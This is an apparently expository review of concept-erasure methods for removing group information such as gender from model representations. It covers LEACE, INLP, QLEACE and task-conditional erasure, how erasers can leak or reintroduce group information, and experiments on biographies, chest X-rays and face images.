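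The theorem also explains why INLP needs so many rounds. A probe's weights usually don't point along the line between the group means, because the probe also corrects for how other features vary together. Removing the direction of the weights therefore leaves part of the difference in means, which the next probe detects. For two groups, removing one dimension is enough if that dimension is the line between the group means.

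Many transformations meet the condition. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the representations least on average:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the overall mean from $x$ and multiplies by $W$, which rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions. $P$ then picks out the part correlated with the group labels, $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from $x$. No other linear change that achieves guardedness gives a smaller mean squared distance from the original, and this holds for a broad class of distance measures.

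Suppose each applicant is represented by two numbers, and only the first has a different mean for men and women. The first has a variance of 10 and the second a variance of 4, and applicants average one point higher on the first for each additional point on the second. Replacing everyone's first number with the overall mean produces a mean squared change of 10. LEACE instead replaces it with the best linear prediction from the second number, so an applicant 3 points above average on the second is now 3 points above average on the first. Both methods make the group means equal, but the rescaling in LEACE reduces the mean squared change to 6.

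With two groups, the formula can be rewritten in a more revealing way:

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\hat z(x) - p}{R^2}\,(\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the group means, $p$ is the share of people in A, $\hat z(x)$ is the least-squares linear estimate of whether a person belongs to A, and $R^2$ is the share of the variation in membership that this estimate explains. LEACE thus moves each person's representation along the line between the two means, by an amount that depends on $\hat z(x)$. Once fitted, it does not need anyone's group label, but it still uses an estimate of group membership, as the best group-blind decision rules do.

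### Two groups with the same mean

Equal means do not make two groups indistinguishable, as the job applicants with unequal spreads showed. Suppose their scores are again bell-shaped and centred on 55, but with a standard deviation of 10 in A and 5 in B. A linear probe trained in the usual way can only guess, but scores far from 55 are more common in A. The two curves cross where

$$\tfrac{1}{10}\,e^{-d^2/200} = \tfrac{1}{5}\,e^{-d^2/50}$$

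with $d$ the distance from 55, which gives $d \approx 6.8$. A rule that guesses "A" for anyone further than 6.8 points from the centre and "B" for the rest is right about 50% of the time for A and 83% for B, or 66% overall.

A linear rule can still partly predict the group from such data, because the theorem covers only convex penalties, and counting mistakes is not a convex penalty. A cut-off chosen by counting mistakes, with "A" guessed above 61.8 and "B" below it, is right 58% of the time. The INLP paper defined guardedness by accuracy, so the two papers use the term for slightly different conditions. The difference matters for decisions. Belrose and colleagues list statistical parity for every linear classifier among the conditions equivalent to equal means, but this can hold only for the classifier's average score. With a pass mark of 65, 16% of A would pass and 2% of B.

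A neural network can easily measure distance from 55. One unit can output how far a score lies above 55 and give zero otherwise, a second can do the same for scores below 55, and the sum of the two is the distance. So if a guarded representation feeds into further layers, they can in principle recover the group from differences in spread. QLEACE, a later extension, also equalises the spreads. To limit recovery by later layers, Belrose and colleagues erase the group information again at every layer.

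### How a linear classifier can still leak the group

The INLP paper addresses worries about depth by applying the erasure just before a network's last layer, where only one linear step remains. It argues that this step cannot take the group into account. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022), which shares two authors with the INLP paper, identifies a gap in that argument. The last layer computes one linear score for each possible label, and these scores are uninformative about the group on average. But the classifier then picks the label with the highest score, which is not a linear operation.

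In a hypothetical dataset, all surgeons and plumbers are men and all nurses and librarians are women. The representation puts surgeons at (1, 1), nurses at (−1, 1), plumbers at (−1, −1) and librarians at (1, −1), with equal numbers of each. Men and women both average (0, 0), so gender is linearly guarded. A linear classifier can still label everyone's profession correctly by taking the dot product of each person's point with each profession's corner and choosing the highest score. Anyone who sees the label then knows the person's gender.

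A single straight line could predict gender fairly well here, since separating the surgeons' corner from the rest and guessing "man" only there is right 75% of the time. With more labels, this evidence that the representation still contains gender information becomes weaker. If 50 professions are arranged around a circle, alternating between all male and all female, the best single line is right only 52% of the time, although the 50 labels still reveal gender completely.

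If the task has only two labels, the leak is limited. A linear classifier's yes-or-no answer records which side of a line the person falls on, and a linear probe on the representation could draw the same line, so the answer can't reveal more than such probes could already extract. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell turn this into a bound for two groups of equal size. If no linear rule identifies the group with accuracy more than $\varepsilon$ above 50%, the groups' rates of "yes" differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. In the example with spreads of 10 and 5, the best cut-off identifies the group with accuracy 8 points above chance, and 25% of A and 9% of B fall above it, a gap of 16 points. However, the bound requires guardedness in terms of accuracy, which equal means alone do not guarantee.

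The researchers tested both cases on Bias in Bios, a collection of short web biographies labeled by gender and by one of 28 professions. They represented each biography with BERT, a language model from 2018, and erased gender with a linear method. After erasure, probes for gender did at most 2 points better than always guessing the same gender. With two professions at a time, ordinary profession classifiers leaked very little about gender. When the researchers deliberately built classifiers to leak gender, four to eight labels were enough to recover it almost perfectly.

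Those labels no longer stood for professions, because they had been optimized to reveal gender. The experiment therefore proves that a leak is possible, but not that an ordinary 28-profession classifier leaks as much. It also shows that a linear classifier's decisions can depend on the group even when a linear probe fails to recover it.

### Making the whole distributions match

Preventing every probe from recovering the group requires representations that are statistically independent of it. LEACE gives a formula for making the group means equal, but nobody has a formula that achieves independence in general. Researchers instead choose a measure of how strongly the representations depend on the group and train a transformation to reduce it.

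Saillenfest and Lemberger use a measure that compares similarities between pairs of representations, within groups and across them. With enough data, it is zero only if the groups' distributions are identical. Their method, LEOPARD, keeps a number of dimensions chosen by the user and discards the rest. It worked better when they ran a version of LEACE first, because the training had trouble with strong linear signals. On GloVe words, this combination reduced a neural probe's accuracy to 51.8%, whereas INLP had left accuracy at 85% on the same kind of data. The embedding stayed usable, as the correlation between its word similarities and human ratings fell only from 0.70 to 0.64.

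Erasing gender from biographies removed more of the other information. BERT represents each biography with 768 numbers. Keeping 50 dimensions reduced a neural probe's accuracy on gender from 99.4% to 54.1%, close to the 53.5% achieved by always answering "man", but a classifier's accuracy on profession also fell, from 80.0% to 54.1%. Keeping 150 dimensions preserved 65.5% accuracy on profession and left gender at 55.9%. The description length of the gender labels, which is the amount of data needed to transmit them, rose from 2.7 kilobits to over 190 with either 50 or 150 dimensions. Description length and probe accuracy can rank methods differently. FaRM, an earlier method, reached 237 kilobits, which suggests stronger erasure, but a probe still identified gender correctly 58.8% of the time.

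*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) measures how strongly a representation depends on the group by searching for smooth functions of the representation whose values correlate with the group. Distance from 55 would be one such function. If no function in a rich enough family correlates with the group, the representation is independent of it. The paper's method, Obliviator, works in rounds. Each round trains a small network to reduce this measure while keeping the output informative about the original representation, then reorganises the output so that the useful information is easier to preserve in the next round. The method can also use task labels, such as professions, to decide what to keep.

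Simai and colleagues penalise the same kind of dependence but protect the rest of the information differently. One network compresses the representation into a code, and a second reconstructs the original from the code and the group label. Because the label supplies the group, the code can omit it, but it must keep everything else for the reconstruction to succeed. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the group, the code retains as much information as any group-independent code could.

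This theorem about nonlinear erasure has demanding conditions. It describes a perfect result, which training may not reach. It also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the group, which is false for biographies because men and women are distributed differently across professions. In a simulation, the researchers gradually tied one useful feature to the group. Probes for the group stayed at chance throughout, but the method lost more and more of the tied feature, while two unrelated features survived almost intact.

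The table compares the three methods on the BERT biographies. The figures for Akbari and colleagues come from the comparison by Simai and colleagues.

| Representation | Gender probe | Profession classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Saillenfest and Lemberger, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Saillenfest and Lemberger, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Akbari and colleagues, no profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
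| Akbari and colleagues, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Simai and colleagues, no profession labels | about 56% | about 74% |

The papers use different probes, so small differences between their results mean little, and Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs for each method. Even so, the loss in profession accuracy from reducing probe accuracy on gender to about 56% has clearly fallen, from roughly 15 to 25 points to about 6.

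The loss of accuracy also depends on the model. On representations from DeepSeek, a larger language model, Simai and colleagues kept accuracy at 76% for profession, with gender at around 57%. On those from LLaMA, they kept 81% for profession, but gender stayed at around 63%. Akbari and colleagues take such differences as a sign that the loss reflects how a given model has mixed the two attributes, and not only a link between them in the world. The link in the data matters too. They erased race, inferred from dialect, from representations of tweets until probes identified it correctly 55% of the time. When both races were equally common among happy and sad tweets, accuracy on sentiment fell from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of the happy tweets came from one race and 80% of the sad ones from the other, it fell from 72.4% to 57.8%.

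### How far to trust a probe at chance

All the gender figures in the table are lower limits on what someone could recover, since a better probe might recover more. Akbari and colleagues found an example while testing a simplified version of their method. Neural probes performed at chance on the erased representation, which would normally count as success, but a support vector machine, an older kind of nonlinear classifier, got about 80% on the same data. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions and retrained the neural probes, they matched the support vector machine, which showed that the first probes had failed to learn gender information that was still in the representation.

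Because of this, Akbari and colleagues score each representation by the best of ten probes (three neural networks and seven support vector machines). Simai and colleagues mainly use a deeper network and check it against other kinds of probe. On biographies, these other probes predicted gender at most about 3 points better than always guessing the same answer. On a dataset of tweets balanced by race, a four-layer network scored 52.9%, but a probe that looks up the most similar tweets scored 57.3%.

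They also tested for independence without a probe. The test measures the dependence between code and group, then shuffles the group labels 500 times and measures it again each time. A sample fails if its real value stands out from the shuffled ones. If the code were independent of group, about one sample in 20 would fail by chance. On the balanced dataset, none of the 20 samples failed at 1,000 tweets each, 4 failed at 2,000, and 13 failed at 5,000. With the original BERT representations, every sample failed, even at 1,000. Erasure made the dependence at least 84 times weaker, but the test could still detect it with enough data.

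Fairness figures in two of the papers suggest that erasure may leave more gender information than the probes detected. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained a profession classifier on their 50-dimension representations and compared the share of women it placed in each profession with the share of men. The differences summed to 0.29 over all professions, down from 0.57 before erasure. If half this total replaces the gap in acceptance rates in the formula of Aalmoes and colleagues, an observer who sees only the predicted profession could infer gender with a balanced accuracy of about 57%, which is 7 points above chance. The gender probe, which used the whole representation, beat a constant guess by less than one point. Akbari and colleagues report an average difference of 0.0147 per profession after erasure, or 0.41 over all 28, and the same calculation gives 60%. They do not state at which stage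 of erasure they took this figure, so it may come from before the end. If it comes from the end, the profession classifier's output predicted gender better than the probes trained to do so.

Part of this leak occurs because men and women do different jobs, so even correct predictions of profession reveal gender. That part is weak evidence of stereotyping. A better test is whether the classifier recognises, say, female surgeons as reliably as male ones. Before erasure, the typical gap between the sexes in recognition rate was 0.156, and the gap had a correlation of 0.84 with the share of women in the profession. The classifier was better at recognising women in mostly female jobs and men in mostly male ones.

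With 50 dimensions, the gap fell to 0.082 and the correlation to almost exactly zero. With 250 dimensions, where gender is easier to recover, the gap was still 0.106, but the correlation had already dropped to 0.13, and the classifier got 70.1% of professions right. Most of the stereotyped pattern therefore disappeared well before gender became hard to recover. A developer who wants to stop the stereotype may not need full erasure, and one who reports only how well a probe finds gender will miss this difference.

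## Can an erasure method write the group back into the data?

An eraser such as LEACE leaves some group information in the data but doesn't add any. Other erasers can add it, because they need to know the group of every case they edit. The edit may then reveal which group a case came from, so a probe may predict the group better than before the correction.

### Why one rule for everyone adds no information

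Suppose a developer fixes a transformation and applies it to every applicant's representation without looking at the applicant's group. Anything that a probe can learn from the edited representation, somebody with the original could learn too, by applying the transformation and then running the same probe. The best possible probe on the edited data therefore can't beat the best possible probe on the original. Mathematicians call this the data-processing inequality:

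$$I(f(X); Z) \le I(X; Z)$$

Here $X$ is the representation, $Z$ is the group and $f$ is the transformation. $I$ is mutual information, the average amount of information that one quantity provides about another. The inequality still holds if $f$ adds random noise that is independent of the group. It also holds if the developer uses group labels to design $f$, as long as $f$ does not receive the label of the person it is applied to.

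The argument fails if $f$ takes the group as a second input. Someone with only the original representation can't reproduce the edit, because they don't know which group's version to apply. The edited representation can therefore contain information about the group label that the original didn't.

The inequality limits the amount of information, but not how easy it is to extract. In the earlier example, the two groups both average 55 but differ in spread. Replacing every score with its distance from 55 would let a linear probe partly tell the groups apart, as a nonlinear probe already could.

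Most erasers, including INLP, LEACE and the methods of Saillenfest and Lemberger and of Simai and colleagues, treat every case alike. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) includes this in its definition of the task, so that an eraser also works for people whose group nobody has recorded.

### How two corrections can mark two groups

Suppose applicants have whole-number scores from −5 to 5. Groups A and B both average 0, but their standard deviations are 1.35 and 1.65. To equalise the spreads, a developer multiplies A's scores by 1.1 and B's by 0.9, which makes both standard deviations about 1.5.

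| Original score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A after correction | 0 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| B after correction | 0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4.5 |

Negative scores follow the same pattern, so every value except 0 now identifies its group. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped and the groups are equal in size, the best guess from an original score is right only 55% of the time. After the correction, it is right 88% of the time, and the only mistakes are on members of B who scored 0. A probe that relies on averages and spreads would not detect the groups, since both now match.

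Finer scores would reduce the problem but not remove it. If applicants could score any value between −5 and 5, A's corrected scores would run from −5.5 to 5.5 and B's from −4.5 to 4.5, so a corrected score of 5 could come only from A.

Developers have a reason to give an eraser the labels anyway, because it can then make smaller changes. EleutherAI, a research group, describes such a method, Oracle LEACE, in a blog post. For two groups it is

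$$x' = x + (p - z)(\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

where $z$ is 1 for members of A and 0 for members of B, $p$ is A's share of the population, and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the group means. Taking 5 points from every member of A and giving 5 to every member of B, when the averages are 60 and 50, is an example of this formula. Ordinary LEACE uses an estimate of the group in place of $z$. In the earlier example of applicants represented by two numbers, LEACE made a mean squared change of 6. If the group means differ by 2 points and the groups are the same size, Oracle LEACE moves everybody by 1 point, a mean squared change of only 1.

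Both methods stop linear probes from predicting the erased label. But in preliminary experiments, EleutherAI found that deep networks trained from scratch on data edited by Oracle LEACE often predicted the label better than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI therefore advises against training deep networks on such data. It suspects the method is most useful inside a model that has finished training, which can't adapt to the traces the edit leaves.

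### Traces in medical and financial data

Medical researchers have long used a similar correction. To stop age or sex from influencing a result, they predict each feature from these attributes with a linear regression and keep only the part the regression does not explain. For an attribute with two values, this amounts to subtracting each group's average from its members' features.

Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) tested the practice in *Confound-leakage*. In their harshest test, they removed a label from the data and then trained a classifier to predict it. In one case, the label was whether a bank's customers had signed up for a term deposit. They scored classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. A small decision tree scored 0.75 before the removal and 0.98 after it. The edited features still closely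 matched the originals, with a typical correlation of 0.99.

To test whether the removal had uncovered a real pattern that something else had hidden, the researchers first shuffled each feature among the customers, which broke any link between the features and who had signed up. The tree scored 0.48 on the shuffled features and 0.99 after the researchers removed the label from them. Because the shuffled features contained no information about who had signed up, the removal must have added the information the tree used.

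Features with few possible values were especially prone to leaks, as in the example with whole-number scores. Subtracting a different average from each group turns a feature that is always 0 or 1 into one with four values. With two such features from heart patients, removing the diagnosis raised a decision tree's AUC from 0.74 to 0.99 and shrank the tree from 117 nodes to 5. Distributions with unusual shapes also caused leaks, since subtracting an average can move one group's scores into a gap in the other's. The removal improved nonlinear classifiers' predictions on five to eight of ten public datasets, depending on the type of classifier. It made a linear classifier's predictions worse, as the researchers had expected.

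In practice, the attribute removed usually differs from the one predicted, and the leak is smaller. Hamdan and colleagues removed age, sex, education and a depression score from speech recordings, and the AUC for diagnosing attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Removing the depression score seems to have caused most of this rise. Removing that score alone gave an AUC of 0.91, and still gave 0.84 when the speech features were shuffled.

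The evidence for social attributes is weaker. Kuhles, Hamdan and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, removed sex, age and education from the speech features of 231 German speakers, then predicted how fast each person completed two timed tests of attention and mental flexibility. Predictions were slightly better after the removal, so the researchers concluded that the three attributes had leaked into the features. On one test, the speech features explained 26% of the variation in speed, but when the researchers shuffled those features 1,000 times, about a fifth of the shuffled versions did at least as well. The study did not directly test whether a probe could predict a speaker's sex from the corrected features.

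Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023) did test for sex, in *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*. They removed race, sex and age from representations of chest X-rays by the same kind of regression, which also needs these attributes for every new patient. The AUC for predicting sex fell from 0.979 to 0.507. However, they used only linear probes, which this correction is designed to defeat.

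He, Li and colleagues (2026) used a nonlinear probe to test the method in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. The erased attribute was whether a patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for a collapsed lung. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the probe's AUC for detecting the tube rose after erasure in all three image models, from 0.877 to 0.944, from 0.814 to 0.880, and from 0.803 to 0.946.

They attribute the rise to subtracting the whole difference between the groups, including the part that comes from the diagnosis. Suppose a feature is 10 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0 for everybody else, with or without a tube. If 90% of patients with tubes have a collapsed lung and 10% of the others do, the feature averages 9 with a tube and 1 without. Subtracting each group's average leaves collapsed-lung patients at 1 if they have a tube and 9 if they don't. Only the diagnosis could be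 read from the original feature, but now the tube can be too. An eraser that applied the same transformation to every patient could not have added this information, because the data-processing inequality also holds within each diagnosis.

### Image classifiers that learned from the traces

The most detailed study of the problem is *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, in which Quirke and Belrose (2025) introduce QLEACE, the extension of LEACE that also equalises spreads. It gives all classes the same correlations between features as well. To do this with the smallest possible change, it uses a separate transformation for each class. For a single feature, the transformation is

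$$x' = \frac{\bar\sigma}{\sigma_i}(x - m_i) + \bar m$$

where $m_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of class $i$, and $\bar m$ and $\bar\sigma$ are their averages over the classes, weighted by size. With standard deviations of 1.35 and 1.65, it multiplies scores by 1.11 in A and 0.91 in B, almost the same as in the example above. With many features, matrices take the place of the standard deviations.

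Quirke and Belrose applied this to three image datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFARNet and Street View House Numbers, and trained networks to predict the erased classes. The networks ranged from simple feedforward ones to two modern image classifiers, ConvNeXt V2 and Swin Transformer V2, which they trained only on CIFAR-10. They tracked each network's loss, which penalizes wrong or unconfident predictions, and used Voita and Titov's online description length to measure how hard the classes were to learn.

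LEACE made learning harder for every kind of network. QLEACE usually slowed simple feedforward networks even more. ConvNeXt and Swin also had higher losses with QLEACE than with LEACE at first. But after about 16 passes through the training images, their QLEACE losses fell sharply, ending below those of the same networks trained on unedited images. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring.

The table gives description lengths for versions of CIFAR-10 in which every pixel position had first been rescaled to the same average and spread.

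| Network | Unedited | LEACE | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feedforward | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 |
| LeNet (an early image classifier) | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 |

For ConvNeXt, erasing the classes cut their description length to about a third. Swin's description length rose even though the erasure backfired, because the measure covers all of training and Swin's loss stayed high for a long time before it improved. A developer who stopped training early, or who tested only a simple network, would have thought the erasure had worked. But backfiring does not always require a modern network, since it also occurred with every two- and three-layer feedforward network on CIFARNet.

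Quirke and Belrose attribute the effect to the limits on pixel values. Every pixel value is between 0 and 255, so all images lie inside the same box in a space with one dimension per pixel. QLEACE stretches and tilts this box differently for each class, just as the two groups' scores ended up with different ranges. A flexible enough network can learn to recognise the resulting shapes.

The experiments erased labels for kinds of object and for the digits on houses, not for social groups. The data-processing argument also applies to race or gender, because it doesn't depend on what a label means, but the size of the effect may differ. Images have thousands of values with hard limits, which leave clear traces, and the networks were trained on the edited images from the start. A language model's representations may have no such limits, and developers often edit them after the model has finished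 training. The risk is greatest where somebody trains a new nonlinear classifier on the corrected data, as a hospital or an employer might.

### Erasing without the labels, or matching everything

Quirke and Belrose also built a version that applies the same transformation to every image, called approximate label-free QLEACE (ALF-QLEACE). It applies LEACE, then repeatedly finds the direction in which some class's spread differs most from the average and deletes that direction from every image. This cannot add information about the class, but it leaves part of the difference in spreads and may leave more complicated differences. Removing every difference in spread could require deleting everything. With only one score per applicant, for instance, any rescaling that treats everybody alike leaves B's spread larger than A's by the same ratio, so the difference disappears only if everybody gets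 the same score.

Deleting more did not always make the classes harder to learn, either. In most cases ALF-QLEACE slowed learning less than LEACE alone, although it includes LEACE as its first step. ConvNeXt had a slightly shorter description length on the rescaled CIFAR-10 images than on unedited ones (4.92 against 5.09). The information cannot have increased, so the deleted directions had probably been making the remaining information harder to use.

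An eraser that receives the labels is safe if it makes the groups' whole distributions identical, because no probe can then distinguish the groups, even though the eraser treated them differently. The averaged-distribution formula for fair predictions does this by matching people of equal rank. Whole-number scores also require breaking ties at random. In the example, about 30% of A and 24% of B score 0, and a fixed rule has to move everyone in a group with the same score to the same place. Random tie-breaking solves this by spreading the people who score 0 over a range of ranks.

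Representations with hundreds of dimensions are much harder to match exactly. Saillenfest (2026) attempts this in *MUtE*, which gives each group its own reversible transformation onto one shared distribution. The method uses true group labels to fit the transformations, but a classifier then guesses from each representation which one to apply, so not everybody's label is needed. Since the guess comes from the representation, it adds no information about the group. But if the classifier mistakes a member of B for a member of A, it applies the wrong transformation, and Saillenfest shows that such errors prevent the distributions from matching exactly. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* avoids these errors by assuming that the groups' representations never overlap, so that the group is always certain before the erasure. Where they overlap, using true labels would prevent these errors,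 but any remaining mismatch between the distributions could then reveal something about a person's group that the original representation did not.

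## What happens when the task itself is correlated with the group?

Erasure is simplest when the task doesn't depend on group information. But if most of the engineers in a dataset are men, a model that recognises engineers also reveals some information about gender. A developer then has to choose between removing everything that predicts gender and removing only the gender information that occupation doesn't already provide. A representation that meets the first goal and still separates the occupations necessarily fails the second, even though the first sounds stricter.

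### What the task label gives away

Suppose 80% of the men and 20% of the women in a set of CVs are engineers, and everyone else is a nurse. Somebody who knows only people's occupations can rank engineers as more likely to be men. To score that ranking, draw one man and one woman at random. In 64% of draws the man is the engineer and the woman is the nurse, so the ranking is right. In another 32% the two share an occupation, and a tie counts as half right. The ranking therefore has an AUC of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance. He and colleagues give a general formula for the best AUC that a task label with two values allows:

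$$\text{AUC}_{\text{label}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{|\beta|}{2}$$

Here $\beta$ is the difference between the groups' rates of the task label, which is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the example.

Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, call this fundamental leakage, because revealing the label also reveals whatever can be inferred from it. This leakage can be substantial. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) found that, in two large image collections, the correct labels alone were enough to identify the main person's gender about 68% of the time.

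Conditional leakage is the information that a representation gives about the group among people with the same task label. The CV representation has it if, for example, it helps to tell female engineers from male ones. Without conditional leakage, a classifier's scores have the same distribution for male and female engineers, and likewise for nurses. The classifier then satisfies equalized odds, which *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) defines as independence between prediction and group among people with the same true label.

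A representation without conditional leakage can't give an attacker a higher AUC than the label does. A higher AUC therefore proves conditional leakage, but a lower one doesn't rule it out.

### Why an eraser cannot remove both

The proof needs only averages. Let $\mu_1$ be the mean representation of engineers and $\mu_0$ that of nurses, and let $\pi_z$ be the share of group $z$ who are engineers. Suppose that men and women have the same mean within each occupation, so that there is no linear conditional leakage. Each group's overall mean is then a weighted average of the two occupations' means:

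$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=z] = \mu_0 + \pi_z(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Subtracting one group's mean from the other's gives

$$\text{gap between groups} = \beta\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

LEACE, like any eraser that achieves linear guardedness, makes the left side zero. If $\beta$ is not zero, $\mu_1$ must then equal $\mu_0$, and no linear signal separates engineers from nurses. So if an eraser gives men and women the same mean but engineers and nurses still have different means, men and women must differ within at least one occupation.

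He and colleagues extend the result to nonlinear erasure by applying the same algebra to the probability of any event instead of the mean. With two task labels and a nonzero $\beta$, a representation that is fully independent of the group but still informative about the task must depend on the group within at least one label.

In a simple example, each person is described by two numbers. The first is 10 for engineers and 0 for nurses, and the second is 10 for women and 0 for men. The only combination of the two with the same average for women and men is the first number plus 0.6 times the second.

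| Person | First number | Second number | What erasure leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male engineer | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Female engineer | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Male nurse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Female nurse | 0 | 10 | 6 |

Men and women now both average 8. Before the erasure, a classifier could read a person's occupation from the first number, which was the same for men and women in the same job. But the only number left mixes occupation with gender, so the correction has put gender into the occupation score.

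Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, produced this effect with INLP, which repeatedly removes a probe's direction. They trained a classifier to detect number words in sentences and used INLP to remove sentence length so that the classifier would not rely on it. In one version of the data, the length and task labels agreed 80% of the time. When the classifier's accuracy began to drop, a common signal to stop, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before the correction. Further rounds reduced accuracy to chance. The probe for length had also learned to use number words, so removing its direction damaged both features.

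If $\beta$ is zero, the conflict disappears, but conditional leakage may remain. Suppose that group and task label are two independent coin flips, and the representation records only whether they match. By itself, the representation gives no information about the group, but anyone who also knows the task label can work out the group exactly. Developers can bring $\beta$ closer to zero by discarding examples, but *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* found that this made the models worse and reduced gender information more slowly in their predictions than in the labels.

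### Erasing within each task label

He and colleagues propose removing only the group differences within each task label. In the example, men and women in the same job differ only in the second number, so the eraser deletes it and keeps the first. The groups still average 8 and 2, but the only way to infer gender is through occupation.

Task-conditional LEACE removes up to two directions when the task has two labels, because the groups may differ differently among engineers than among nurses. Fitting it requires the task label and the group label for every case. After that, it applies the same transformation to everyone, so it needs no labels and can't add information. Eid, Slim and colleagues had already fitted a separate LEACE eraser for each task label in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026). Their system has to predict each case's task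 label to choose an eraser.

In this example, ordinary LEACE shrinks the distance between a male engineer and a female nurse from 10 to 4, a factor of $1-\beta$, and stretches the distance between a female engineer and a male nurse from 10 to 16, a factor of $1+\beta$. This makes classification harder for people who fit the correlation and easier for those who don't. Overall performance falls because more people fit the correlation.

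### X-rays that pass an audit

The main experiment used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, the same images on which subtracting group averages made tubes easier to detect. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was the tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. This makes $\beta$ about 0.77, so predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone gives an AUC of 0.886.

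The table gives AUCs for representations from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays.

| What is predicted | Before erasure | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the representation alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

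A standard audit could easily mislead a hospital into concluding that LEACE had worked. The audit trains a linear probe to detect the tube in the corrected data and checks whether it does better than chance. If the hospital uses the same images to fit LEACE and run the audit, the probe scores exactly 0.5, because LEACE equalises the group means on those images. This result is guaranteed, so it is no evidence about new patients, nonlinear probes or differences among patients with the same diagnosis.

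Another check compares the overall AUC of an attacker who has the representation with that of one who knows only the diagnosis. This check can miss what the representation reveals beyond the diagnosis. After LEACE, the attacker with the representation gets 0.804, less than the 0.886 possible from the diagnosis alone, but can still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis with an AUC of 0.771. The overall AUC doesn't reflect this because only about a fifth of the pairs it compares have the same diagnosis, and LEACE makes the other pairs harder to rank.

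The same thing happens with the engineers and nurses. Ranking people by the one remaining number puts the man above the woman in 64% of random pairs of a man and a woman, below the 80% possible from occupation alone. But someone who knows the occupations can subtract 10 from every engineer's number, which leaves 6 for every woman and 0 for every man.

Eid and colleagues relied on the second check in their own evaluation, where the task was to tell whether a person in a photograph was smiling and the hidden attribute was gender. An attacker given the corrected representation identified gender 54.8% of the time, below the 58.0% possible from the correct smile label. The researchers concluded that the representation revealed no more about gender than the task prediction did. But an attacker given only the system's predicted label was right 57.4% of the time. The system computes that label from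 the same representation, so the first attacker evidently missed some of the information about gender that the representation contained.

On the X-rays, task-conditional LEACE recovered 76% of the linear classifier's lost performance. With ordinary LEACE, the classifier ranked an untreated collapsed lung above a lung with neither problem about 81% of the time, but a treated one only 61% of the time. With task-conditional LEACE, it did so about 85% of the time for untreated lungs and 89% for treated ones. The task-conditional version would score worse for privacy in an audit of the whole population (0.857 against 0.804), although the two methods leak about equally within each diagnosis.

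Neither method gave much protection there. Most of the remaining leakage was nonlinear, since a linear attacker who knew the diagnosis got only 0.606 after LEACE. Some of the linear leakage came from applying the eraser to new patients. When the researchers fitted LEACE on the images it was meant to protect, a linear attacker got 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. The task-conditional version lowered both linear scores to about chance, but a neural attacker still got 0.655, compared with 0.740 after LEACE. These estimates are uncertain because only 170 images showed a tube without a collapsed lung.

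Two other image models, BiomedCLIP and DINOv2, gave similar results. LEACE reduced the linear classifier's AUC by about 0.17 in both, and the task-conditional version recovered about three-quarters of that loss. Neural attackers reached AUCs between 0.72 and 0.74 within diagnoses, whichever method the researchers used.

### Faces with weaker correlations

Because a single medical example can't show how the effect depends on $\beta$, He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a set of 202,599 face photographs. In each pair, one attribute was the task and the other was to be hidden. The strongest correlation was between smiling and high cheekbones, with a $\beta$ of 0.684, but most pairs were only weakly correlated. Most of the hidden attributes were features such as blond hair or earrings, so these experiments are better evidence about the mathematics than about protected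 groups.

After LEACE, linear probes had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data for all four image models and averaged about 0.54 to 0.55 on new faces. Neural attackers reached 0.86 to 0.90 on new faces. Their average AUC was in the same range among faces with the same task label, where LEACE left over 91% of the original above-chance leakage. Linear leakage was larger for strongly correlated pairs, as the theory predicts. For CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, a linear attacker who knew the task label averaged 0.579 over all pairs and 0.619 over the most correlated third.

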